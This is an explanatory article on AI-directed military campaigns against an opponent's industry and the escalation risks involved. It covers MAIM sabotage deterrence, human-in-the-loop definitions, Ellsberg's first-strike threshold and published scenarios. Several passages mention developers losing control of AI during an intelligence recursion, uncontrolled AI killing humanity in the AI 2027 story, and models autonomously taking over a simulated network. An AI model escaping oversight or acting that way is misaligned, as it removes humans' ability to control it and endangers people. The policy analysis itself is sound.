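# AI-run military campaigns against an opponent's industry and the risk of escalation

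## What an AI-run campaign against industry would be

An AI-run campaign against industry is a series of attacks over weeks or months in which a state or coalition uses artificial intelligence to plan, direct or carry out strikes on an opponent's industrial base. The industrial base is everything the opponent needs to build and supply its armed forces, including factories, energy plants, and transport and communication networks. A refinery, for example, is part of the industrial base if the army at the front would eventually run short of fuel without it.

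Destroying a tank weakens an army immediately, but an attack on industry takes longer to have an effect because the army can fight for some time on what it has in store. The attacker is betting that these stores will run out before the opponent can repair the damage or buy elsewhere. The advantage of attacking industry is that it can affect forces the attacker never found, as when a fuel shortage grounds every aircraft.

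RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study of escalation written for the US Air Force, discusses examples at sea from both world wars. In the First World War, Germany attacked merchant shipping with submarines, hoping to strangle the British war economy. Britain held out, and the United States joined the war against Germany. In the Second World War, American submarines attacked Japan's merchant shipping, with almost no effect early in the war but ruinous effect by the end. Ukraine's current drone campaign in Crimea follows similar reasoning over a smaller area. According to AP's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* (2026), Robert Brovdi, who leads Ukraine's drone war, wants to make the occupied peninsula useless to Russia as a staging ground and calls the recent strikes there only a first phase.

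### Four jobs for AI

Suppose a state wants to stop fuel from reaching an opponent's army, and some of that fuel passes through a depot behind the front. AI could take part in an attack on the depot in four ways.

AI could compare images and reports from many sources to identify a depot's storage tanks and rank them on a list of possible targets. It could also plan the strike, proposing which aircraft or drones should go and when, and estimating the harm to people nearby. It could guide the weapon through the last minutes of its approach, so that a drone whose radio link has failed still reaches the tank an operator marked. Or it could decide to attack, in which case someone switches the system on with a general instruction and the software decides the rest, without anyone approving a strike on that particular depot.

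Almost all military AI in service finds targets, plans operations or guides weapons. Decision-support systems do the finding and planning, proposing targets and plans for people to approve. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from a British defence institute, describes such software in the Maven Smart System, the platform US forces used in their air war on Iran. The software merges intelligence, tracks objects, drafts and tests courses of action, matches weapons to targets and assesses the damage afterwards. Armies in Ukraine use AI guidance widely. Until the summer of 2026, both sides had used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting.

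Weapons that attack without human approval predate the current AI boom. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), it arguably met the Pentagon's current definition of an autonomous weapon. But a radar can be found by the signal it transmits, while a fuel depot transmits no such signal, so software has to identify it from other sensor data.

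In an interview with Task & Purpose, David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, drew the line between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling the kill chain". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe a person's role in those steps. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. An officer reads the proposal to strike the depot, and the drone stays on the ground unless the officer approves. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by itself while the officer watches and can call off the attack. With the human out of the loop, the officer launches a drone with orders to attack fuel storage somewhere in a district and learns afterwards that it hit this depot. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites the usual wording for that last case,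 in which the machine selects targets and delivers force "without any human input or interaction".

A human can remain in the loop when software finds targets, plans attacks or guides weapons, as long as a person still chooses what to attack. If the software decides what to attack, the human is either on the loop (able to intervene) or out of the loop (unable to intervene).

The Pentagon divides this scale differently. Its Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (text reproduced in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition expressly includes supervised weapons that an operator can override, so a drone with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets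 or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, which roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop. The two sets of terms match only loosely. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, for example, equates the directive's autonomous weapon with "human out of the loop", and it adds that international forums have no agreed definition. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the directive nowhere requires a human in the loop, though many people believe American policy does.

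The same machine can also be used at different levels of autonomy at different times. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril that can fly a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, and the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that in the field the operator still makes the final decision to attack.

A larger difficulty for a campaign is that these definitions classify one weapon at a time, based on who selected its target. If software sorts ten thousand sites and puts the depot at the top of an officer's list, and the officer approves it, then on paper a person selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous, although the software did nearly all of the selecting. The value of the officer's approval depends on the time available and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.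 According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that plans and carries out many steps before the shot would fall under the directive. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

### How near the partial cases come

In a campaign run entirely by AI, AI systems would choose the sites, send the weapons, check the damage, and keep striking as the opponent repairs. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of any state running such a campaign against another country's industry, though separate parts of one exist.

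The largest case is the 2026 air war on Iran, in which AI helped find targets and plan strikes. Sources disagree about how closely people supervised it. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgment remained central to targeting, while RUSI says the degree of oversight is unclear. RUSI's position seems safer because the details are secret.

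The closest case to a machine choosing its own target is a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians on July 6, 2026. According to Meduza's account of Ukrainian investigators' findings, a person had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it picked its own final target, probably something like the propane tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the same event, but "fully autonomous" overstates the drone's role, since a person chose the station. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a one-time Ukrainian test that went further, giving drones full authority to select and kill targets, but the account comes from a drone developer and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

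Governments are moving towards wider military use of AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in naming targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's initial operating capability. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

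### Escalation and its three forms

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant, so it depends on perception as well as on the action itself. RAND contrasts two parts of the war against Japan. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August each clearly broke with what had come before. The submarine campaign destroyed the Japanese economy, but no single action in it changed the terms of the war. A campaign against industry can therefore do great damage without crossing a line that anyone notices, or cross one on its first day, depending on what the opponent cares about.

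In deliberate escalation, the kind people usually imagine, leaders see that an act will or may cross a line and do it anyway because they expect to gain. Germany escalated deliberately when it waged unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. This was a bad choice, because the United States entered the war far sooner than Berlin had expected.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with an intended act, but the side that acts does not expect it to cross one of the opponent's lines. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces pushed north through Korea. Officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but it did, and two more years of fighting followed. For decades historians thought that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked China. Later research in Chinese records suggested that Beijing's line was the 38th parallel, which the UN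 forces had crossed well before they neared the river.

A smaller case, from Bosnia in 1995, is more relevant to software that plans strikes. NATO planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw their use as a major escalation. A program that matches weapons to targets by cost and likely effect could easily repeat that mistake, because it won't account for a weapon's political meaning unless someone includes it in the calculation.

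Accidental escalation starts with something nobody in command intended. On August 24, 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, the long bombing of British cities. The raids that followed the accident were deliberate, and one form of escalation often sets off another in this way.

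An attack on the fuel depot could lead to any of the three kinds of escalation. A government might bomb it knowing that the opponent has declared such places off limits. A planner might choose it because it supplies the army, unaware that the opponent's nuclear forces also use its fuel. Or a drone might mistake another site for the depot. Threats can deter a government that is weighing whether to escalate, but not a planner who doesn't know that the attack would cross a line. In that case, RAND argues, the danger has to be explained first. Reliable equipment, training and clear orders help prevent accidents. These remedies can conflict. For example, keeping forces ready to fire at very short notice is meant to deter the opponent, but it can make an accident more likely.

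Some scholars think the worry about mishaps is overdone. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (MIT Center for International Studies, 2024) argues that incidents can escalate a crisis but that few wars have begun without a decision by political leaders. That argument is about how wars begin, whereas a campaign against industry would normally take place in a war already under way, where leaders have authorised force in general and the open question is how far it spreads.

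### The ladder, the firebreak and the second strike

The best-known model of escalation comes from the American strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 described conflict between nuclear powers as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a crisis without violence up to all-out nuclear war. More than half of the rungs involve nuclear weapons and only a few involve purely conventional fighting, so the ladder is little help in judging where the bombing of a refinery belongs. RAND also objects that real conflicts can grow in several directions at once, and that it is often unclear which of two steps is higher. It adds that "you cannot fall up a ladder", whereas escalation can happen without anyone trying. RAND prefers the image of people crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

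A firebreak is a recognised line at which escalation may stop, named after the strips of cleared ground used to stop forest fires. The standard example is the first use of nuclear weapons. Such lines hold only because both sides believe in them. A person can also serve as a firebreak. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the case to show what a military could lose by trusting such a system completely and removing the watch officers.

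Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressed to strike first. War is still possible, but only as a considered choice. Stability depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A country that is sure of its second strike can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but if it fears losing its missiles or submarines in the opening hours of a war, it has a reason to use them early. Horowitz expects that the surer states are of their second strike, the less likely they are to hand dangerous decisions to AI.

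Horowitz acknowledges that the argument is theoretical, because militaries are at too early a stage with AI in nuclear systems for an empirical verdict. Much the same is true of AI in attacks on industry, so judging the risk requires combining several kinds of incomplete evidence. Published scenarios lay out a chain of events and expose the assumptions behind it, but they do not establish how likely it is. Strategic theory explains why an opponent might read the loss of a power station as the start of something worse, but not how often opponents do. The record of real campaigns is the best evidence of how fast production falls and recovers and how the victim responds, though people made nearly all the decisions in those campaigns.

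Wargames test human judgment under pressure, although the players know that nobody will die. When language models play the leaders in an invented crisis, researchers can repeat the game hundreds of times and count the outcomes. But a model answering prompts in a simulation is quite different from a system under military command, and newer models may behave differently. Experiments on people who supervise automated targeting are narrower but very practical, because they measure how often those people catch the machine's mistakes.

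## Published scenarios of AI attacks on factories, networks and supply lines

No state has yet run an AI campaign against another country's industry, so the fullest accounts of one are hypothetical. The most discussed scenario describes attacks on the AI industry itself. If a country expects AI to design its weapons and plan its operations, its data centres are part of its industrial base, much as its fuel depots are. Other writers describe attacks carried out by AI, or a lead in AI so large that the country behind might attack to stop its rival.

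### Sabotage as deterrence

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They argue that a state that alone possessed it "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", and that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could succeed.

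They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to attack before its rival has finished building its AI, rather than to retaliate after being attacked. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

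Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. American and Chinese developers may be only months apart, but a recursion could move fast enough to turn that lead into an enormous gap in ability. Hendrycks and Khoja also think developers could plausibly lose control of their AI during a recursion, which would alarm a country's allies as well as its rivals.

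Suppose the United States is moving towards a recursion and China finds out (the roles could be reversed). China first spies on the project to learn how far it has got, then covertly sabotages the long computations that train its models. If the Americans carry on, China moves to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them. After that come wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the assassination of leading researchers and, as the last steps, nuclear weapons. He thinks China is much less likely to take the later steps than the earlier ones.

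In the hoped-for ending, almost none of this happens. The United States foresees the sabotage and so does not start the recursion, China reasons the same way, and both develop AI more slowly while they work out how to check on each other.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the threat of sabotage will arise whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy, but that keeping it stable takes effort. They want states to set out their escalation ladders in advance, so that the victim of a limited attack can recognise it as limited, and to build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people. They also want governments to accept inspections, so that a rival does not bomb a site that only runs a consumer chatbot, and to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could take for a drastic escalation, although this would mean deliberately leaving one of their most valuable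 industries exposed.

The lower steps of the escalation ladder are already possible. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, security at most AI labs is lax, and the most advanced data centres are too large to move underground easily. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had, without human help, taken over its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders. The rest of the scenario assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive lead, that the rival would see it coming, that the rival's sabotage would work, and that the victim would back down instead of retaliating.

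### Whether anyone could see the line

Critics have focused on the second of these assumptions, that a rival would notice in time. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear attack, in which a country can see the missiles and knows who sent them. A government could approach superintelligence in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

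In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, David Abecassis argues that a red line around automated AI research is hard to monitor because AI abilities tend to improve together. Training a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, whatever its makers intended. Its abilities can keep growing after training as people find better ways to use it. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and a foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from outside.

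Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that the plan for getting them is circular. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections. However, a state can only make that threat convincingly if it can already tell when its rival has crossed the line, which is what the inspections are for. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI, which would widen the conflict before anyone had identified a dangerous project.

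*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives an example of how a mistake might lead to an attack. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington activates its sabotage plans and China retaliates. This would be inadvertent escalation of the kind seen in Korea in 1950, since the Americans would think they were responding to a threat, while the Chinese would see an unprovoked attack.

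It is just as easy to miss a rival's advance. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. R1 had cost much less to develop than leading American models and needed less infrastructure, partly because of better algorithms. Anyone who counts only chips and data centres would miss an advance like that. Arnold also notes that spying to measure a rival's progress looks very much like spying to steal its secrets, so even the first step on the ladder can raise tensions.

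Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to notice and act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail to make a line clear, the early attacks will show the other side that it has crossed one.

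Hendrycks and Khoja are right that vague threats can deter. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who fly more cautiously near NATO countries than they would if nobody ever shot at them, although no one has said exactly what would get them shot down. But the power grid example fits MAIM poorly, because the prospect of nuclear retaliation protects the grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja insist elsewhere in the same essay that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. Using early attacks as messages is even riskier, because the victim may misread them, as Serbian leaders misread NATO's Tomahawk strikes in Bosnia.

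### Whether sabotage would work

Deterrence by denial means persuading a rival that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment means threatening enough harm in response to outweigh the gains even if the plan succeeds. MAIM is mainly denial, since the attacks are meant to stop the AI project itself.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop an AI project. Developers who discover sabotage can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, and AI hardware is spread among many operators and differs from site to site. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that neither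 the United States nor China could physically strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

If sabotage only causes delay, it may not deter a government that believes it is racing for permanent security. The attacker would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on power supplies, industries or military forces that have no part in the AI project. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would tend to shift from denial towards punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. For attacks on industry generally, this is the most worrying argument in the debate, because the war widens without anyone making a mistake, as the limited attack fails and the attacker moves on to other targets.

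*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes another way a conflict could escalate. If AI makes surveillance much better, a country may become able to catch saboteurs before they do any harm. A rival that still wanted to stop the country's AI project might then consider firing missiles at the data centre, and so risk nuclear war. Delaney similarly argues that someone who wants MAIM to succeed should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that can hack a data centre has less reason to bomb it.

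The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the US might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that the uncertain danger of American superintelligence was smaller than the danger of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as a success for ambiguous deterrence. If it deters rivals from attacking the power grid, it may also deter them from attacking data centres, which would make the threat behind MAIM much weaker.

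Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably answer part of this by saying that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. Without a declared escalation ladder, they say, a country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry and no hope of catching up, might prefer outright war. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without being decisive. A rival that has to protect its data centres has less money for research, and one that keeps racing after several warnings has shown what it intends. Other states could then consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify these steps, which would carry the greatest risk of a large war.

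Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will set American AI back by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 25% that China attacks effectively and the United States backs down, and about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which could lead to a wider war. Delaney finds the logic of MAIM fairly persuasive, but his figures are one researcher's judgements, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against.

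*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would make a preventive war over AI more or less likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* when they write that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. They don't rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might do so again if it could plainly see a rival's AI improving itself. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they also expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

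International norms once seemed to be another restraint. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that the world regarded missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. That claim has been harder to defend since Iran struck data centres in 2026, although Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Protecting the industry instead

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and then make such attacks pointless. His "Resilient Equilibrium" strategy involves dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure, building in spare capacity, closely monitoring the rival's progress and never falling far behind. Also writing for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They too draw on the Cold War, and want the United States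 to deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry more resilient.

Mazarr says that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his account, nuclear peace held because both sides had a second-strike capability, so striking first gained nothing. MAIM requires both sides to remain vulnerable to a first strike and to watch each other for the moment to launch one. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

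Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would cause more panic than mutual exposure. Which side is right depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. In that case, no single moment would justify an attack, and a country that fell behind could still catch up. But if a recursion could open a decisive gap within months, protected data centres would hide what the rival most needed to see. Mazarr concedes that perceptions matter as much as the facts, and reports that neither Washington nor Beijing has so far acted as if it expected a sudden break.

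### A drone raid planned by general AI

In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from lorries against bombers at Russian air bases far behind the front. In *Ukraine Just Demonstrated What AGI War Could Look Like*, an essay for TIME, Cambridge researcher Harry Law uses the raid to imagine a war run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as a capable person. He divides the operation, which took people eighteen months, into logistics, deception and coordination. He expects AGI to do much of the work in all three, from moving the equipment to guiding the drones as a single group.

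Parts of this were already possible when Law wrote. According to reports he cites, machine learning helped guide the drones in the raid, and software such as Maven already helps with planning. But he assumes a single system that combines these functions, runs an operation over many months, and copes when something goes wrong.

He acknowledges that someone still has to assemble and maintain the drones, handle the explosives and set up communications inside the opponent's country. That is hard to reconcile with his closing claim that the hardware for such a war is ready and only the software is missing. It also affects his forecast, which ranges from AI making such raids slightly faster, in the best case, to a handful of people mounting one "orders of magnitude faster", in the worst. If much of the eighteen months was spent moving and assembling equipment, better planning would save only part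 of that period, and the worst case would need robots as well as software. An MIT SSP notice of a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), points to more modest gains. The RAND researchers advise the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit large numbers, deception, resilience to cyberattack and mission command, in which junior commanders decide for themselves how to carry out their orders.

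The scenario ends when the drones arrive and doesn't cover Russia's response. This is a serious omission, because Law mentions reports that some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons. A planning system might select these aircraft because they bomb Ukrainian cities, while officers in Moscow might see their loss as damage to Russia's second-strike capability. The faster and cheaper such raids become, the more often an opponent will have to decide whether it faces a conventional attack or the start of an attempt to disarm it.

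### A lead large enough to win

MAIM rests on the assumption that superintelligence would bring overwhelming military power, and other writers have tried to describe how it would. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, China steals an advanced American model early in 2027. The US president responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI developer, but these do little damage because China has isolated its main computing site from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and American officials consider physical strikes on Chinese data centres.

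The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, factories turn out robots in huge numbers, and AI that nobody controls kills humanity. In the other, the United States slows down to make its AI safe and reaches an agreement with China. Neither ending includes the strikes on data centres. The authors evidently found it plausible that leaders would consider such a campaign, but did not work out how one would go.

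Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has looked more closely at the industrial side. Rendall and colleagues quote two of its researchers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that without an agreement to slow down "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". In the researchers' argument, AI improves the software that runs AI, then chip design, then chip factories, and each improvement speeds up the next. Forethought's work on what it calls an industrial explosion extends this argument to the physical economy, with AI first directing human workers and robots later building more robots.

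Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may have begun, since AI now does much of the programming at AI companies. The later stages are assumptions, and sceptics have good reason to doubt their speed, because someone still has to test even a clever new weapon, buy it, manufacture it in quantity and train people to use it. This delay gives the trailing country time to respond. That country also has targets, because the leader's advantage depends on vulnerable chip plants, power supplies and factories until the new weapons exist in large numbers.

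The hardest question is whether any lead in AI could overcome nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that AI could locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make possible a missile defence with no gaps. Political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to get round them. Delaney agrees that completely disarming a nuclear power would be very difficult, and notes that even a nearly complete success might leave dozens of warheads. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees "a great deal of hype" in such claims and cites the MAIM proposal as an example.

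For now, Fearon's argument is stronger, because his opponents have to assume abilities that nobody has demonstrated. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

### Chinese writing on systems warfare

Hendrycks, Law and Kokotajlo write mostly as outsiders imagining what armed forces might do. Chinese military writers developed their own theory of attacking an opponent's connected systems well before the present AI boom. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND study of their work, explains that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sees modern war as a contest between whole systems, in which command posts, sensors, weapons, communications and supply depend on one another. In this view, an army can win without destroying most of the enemy's forces if it attacks the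 points that hold the enemy's system together, by physical or electronic means, until the parts can no longer work together.

Under this theory, as in attacks on industry, the attacker tries to disable forces it may never meet, but the main targets are closer to the battlefield. The systems Engstrom describes consist chiefly of military command, intelligence, weapons and support, and they depend much less on a factory than on the link between a radar and a missile battery.

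AI suits systems warfare because finding the critical points in a large network requires analysing large amounts of data quickly. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, but this does not show that the PLA would let software choose targets. Systems warfare is also a theory of how to win, and it does not set out a sequence of events or account for how the other side would react. Such a campaign could still escalate, because the communications and early-warning sensors that support an opponent's conventional forces may also serve its nuclear forces. An attack meant to blind an air defence system could look like preparation for a much more serious attack.

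### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | Who attacks | What they attack | What people hand over to AI | What could stop the escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | A state that fears a rival's superintelligence | AI projects, data centres and their power supply, then possibly targets unrelated to AI | Nothing necessarily, though AI could help with hacking and monitoring | The rival halts its project, or the attacker fears retaliation |
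| Raid run by general AI (Law) | A state or a small group | Military bases far behind the front | Most of the planning, deception and guidance | Law does not say |
| *AI 2027* | The United States, after a Chinese theft | A Chinese AI developer, by cyberattack | AI research, and later much of government and industry | An American slowdown and an agreement with China, in one of the two endings |
| Chinese systems warfare | The PLA, in a war already under way | The links between an opponent's forces, sensors and commanders | Unspecified | The opponent's forces stop working as a system |

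The attacks in MAIM and *AI 2027* begin in peacetime, so whoever orders the first missile strike on a data centre is also deciding whether to start a war. Law and the Chinese theorists describe attacks during a war, where the decision is how far to extend it. A government could easily give less thought to extending a war than to starting one, particularly if software presents a refinery or a communications hub as one more item on a long list.

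People make the important decisions in most of these scenarios. Arnold mentions only in passing that a state might set its sabotage plans to start automatically. The main safeguard in MAIM is that the victim recognises that an attack is limited and decides not to answer with a larger one. If both sides automated their responses, each would have to build that restraint into its software in advance and trust the other to have done the same.

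None of the scenarios follows a campaign through its later weeks. They move from the attack straight to surrender, agreement or disaster. Throughout a campaign as long as the submarine war against Japan, the victim repairs damage, disperses its production and looks for ways to hit back.

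## How attacks on industry could escalate, in theory

When a country attacks an opponent's industry, each side has to guess what the other will do next. Strategists have described several ways in which either side's guess could turn a limited campaign into a much larger war. Most of their theory comes from the Cold War and deals with missiles and command networks, so it fits some industrial targets much better than others. Escalation can happen in all these ways without AI, but AI could make each of them faster or harder to notice in time.

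### The pressure to strike first

A government that believes an attack is coming may expect to lose less by attacking first. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) calculates how likely the government must think an attack is before striking first becomes the better choice. The paper is about surprise nuclear attack, but its arithmetic applies to any war in which striking first reduces the damage the opponent can do.

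Let F be a state's loss if it strikes first and S its loss if the opponent does, and count peace as a loss of 0. Let p be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that the opponent will attack. Striking first costs F. Waiting costs S with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is p × S on average. The state therefore gains by striking first when p × S is greater than F, or

p > F/S

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". With F = 60 and S = 100, the state does better to wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 60%. If the opponent acquires AI that can plan and repeat strikes so quickly that the state would lose far more before it could disperse or repair anything, S might rise to 200, and the threshold would fall to 30%. Even if the opponent does not intend to attack, the state could then strike in response to an ambiguous warning that it would once have waited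 out.

Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, argue that AI could raise S through cyberattacks. Cyberattacks have had little effect in wars between evenly matched opponents, partly because victims recover quickly, as Ukraine did at the start of Russia's 2022 invasion. Bahrami and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of operations human attackers can run at once. If AI could launch new attacks faster than the victim repaired the damage from old ones, temporary damage would in effect become permanent. This forecast depends on AI helping attackers more than it helps those repairing the damage.

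The example also assumes that a country loses nothing by waiting if the feared attack never comes, which is wrong for a country that is already losing a refinery every week and is deciding whether to widen the war. Ellsberg listed losses in a limited war among the things that could make waiting less attractive. If the loss from carrying on as before is N, the threshold becomes (F − N)/(S − N). With N = 40 and the original figures, it falls from 60% to about 33%, and with S = 200 as well, it is 12.5%. A campaign against industry can therefore bring the victim closer to a drastic step through the damage it does, even if the campaign never gets faster.

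The threshold calculation takes p as given, but Ellsberg recognised that each side's fear can feed the other's. If one state's threshold falls and its opponent knows it, the opponent has more reason to expect an attack and so to strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied whether this "multiplier" effect could trap two perfectly rational players. The calculation also assumes a deliberate choice, but Ellsberg warned that leaders might act on impulse or subordinates without orders.

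Governments also have to guess at F and S. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) draws a parallel with 1914, when railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the defender but leaders believed they favoured the attacker. That belief helped drive the rush to war. Many people now believe that AI favours whoever strikes first, and this belief could be dangerous even if it is also wrong.

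The argument for striking first is weaker for factories than for weapons. Striking first reduces a state's losses only if it destroys whatever the opponent would have attacked with. Bombing the opponent's steelworks does not protect the state's own from attack a week later. The pressure to strike first therefore applies mainly to airfields, launchers and the networks that control them.

Ellsberg's remedy was to make forces harder to destroy, for example by putting missiles on submarines, so that the opponent would gain little from striking first. He was much more critical of a plan to base American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. These missiles would have threatened the Soviet Union but could not have survived a Soviet attack, which would have given both sides more reason to strike early. An AI command system that depended on a few exposed data centres would have the same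 flaw.

### Flash war

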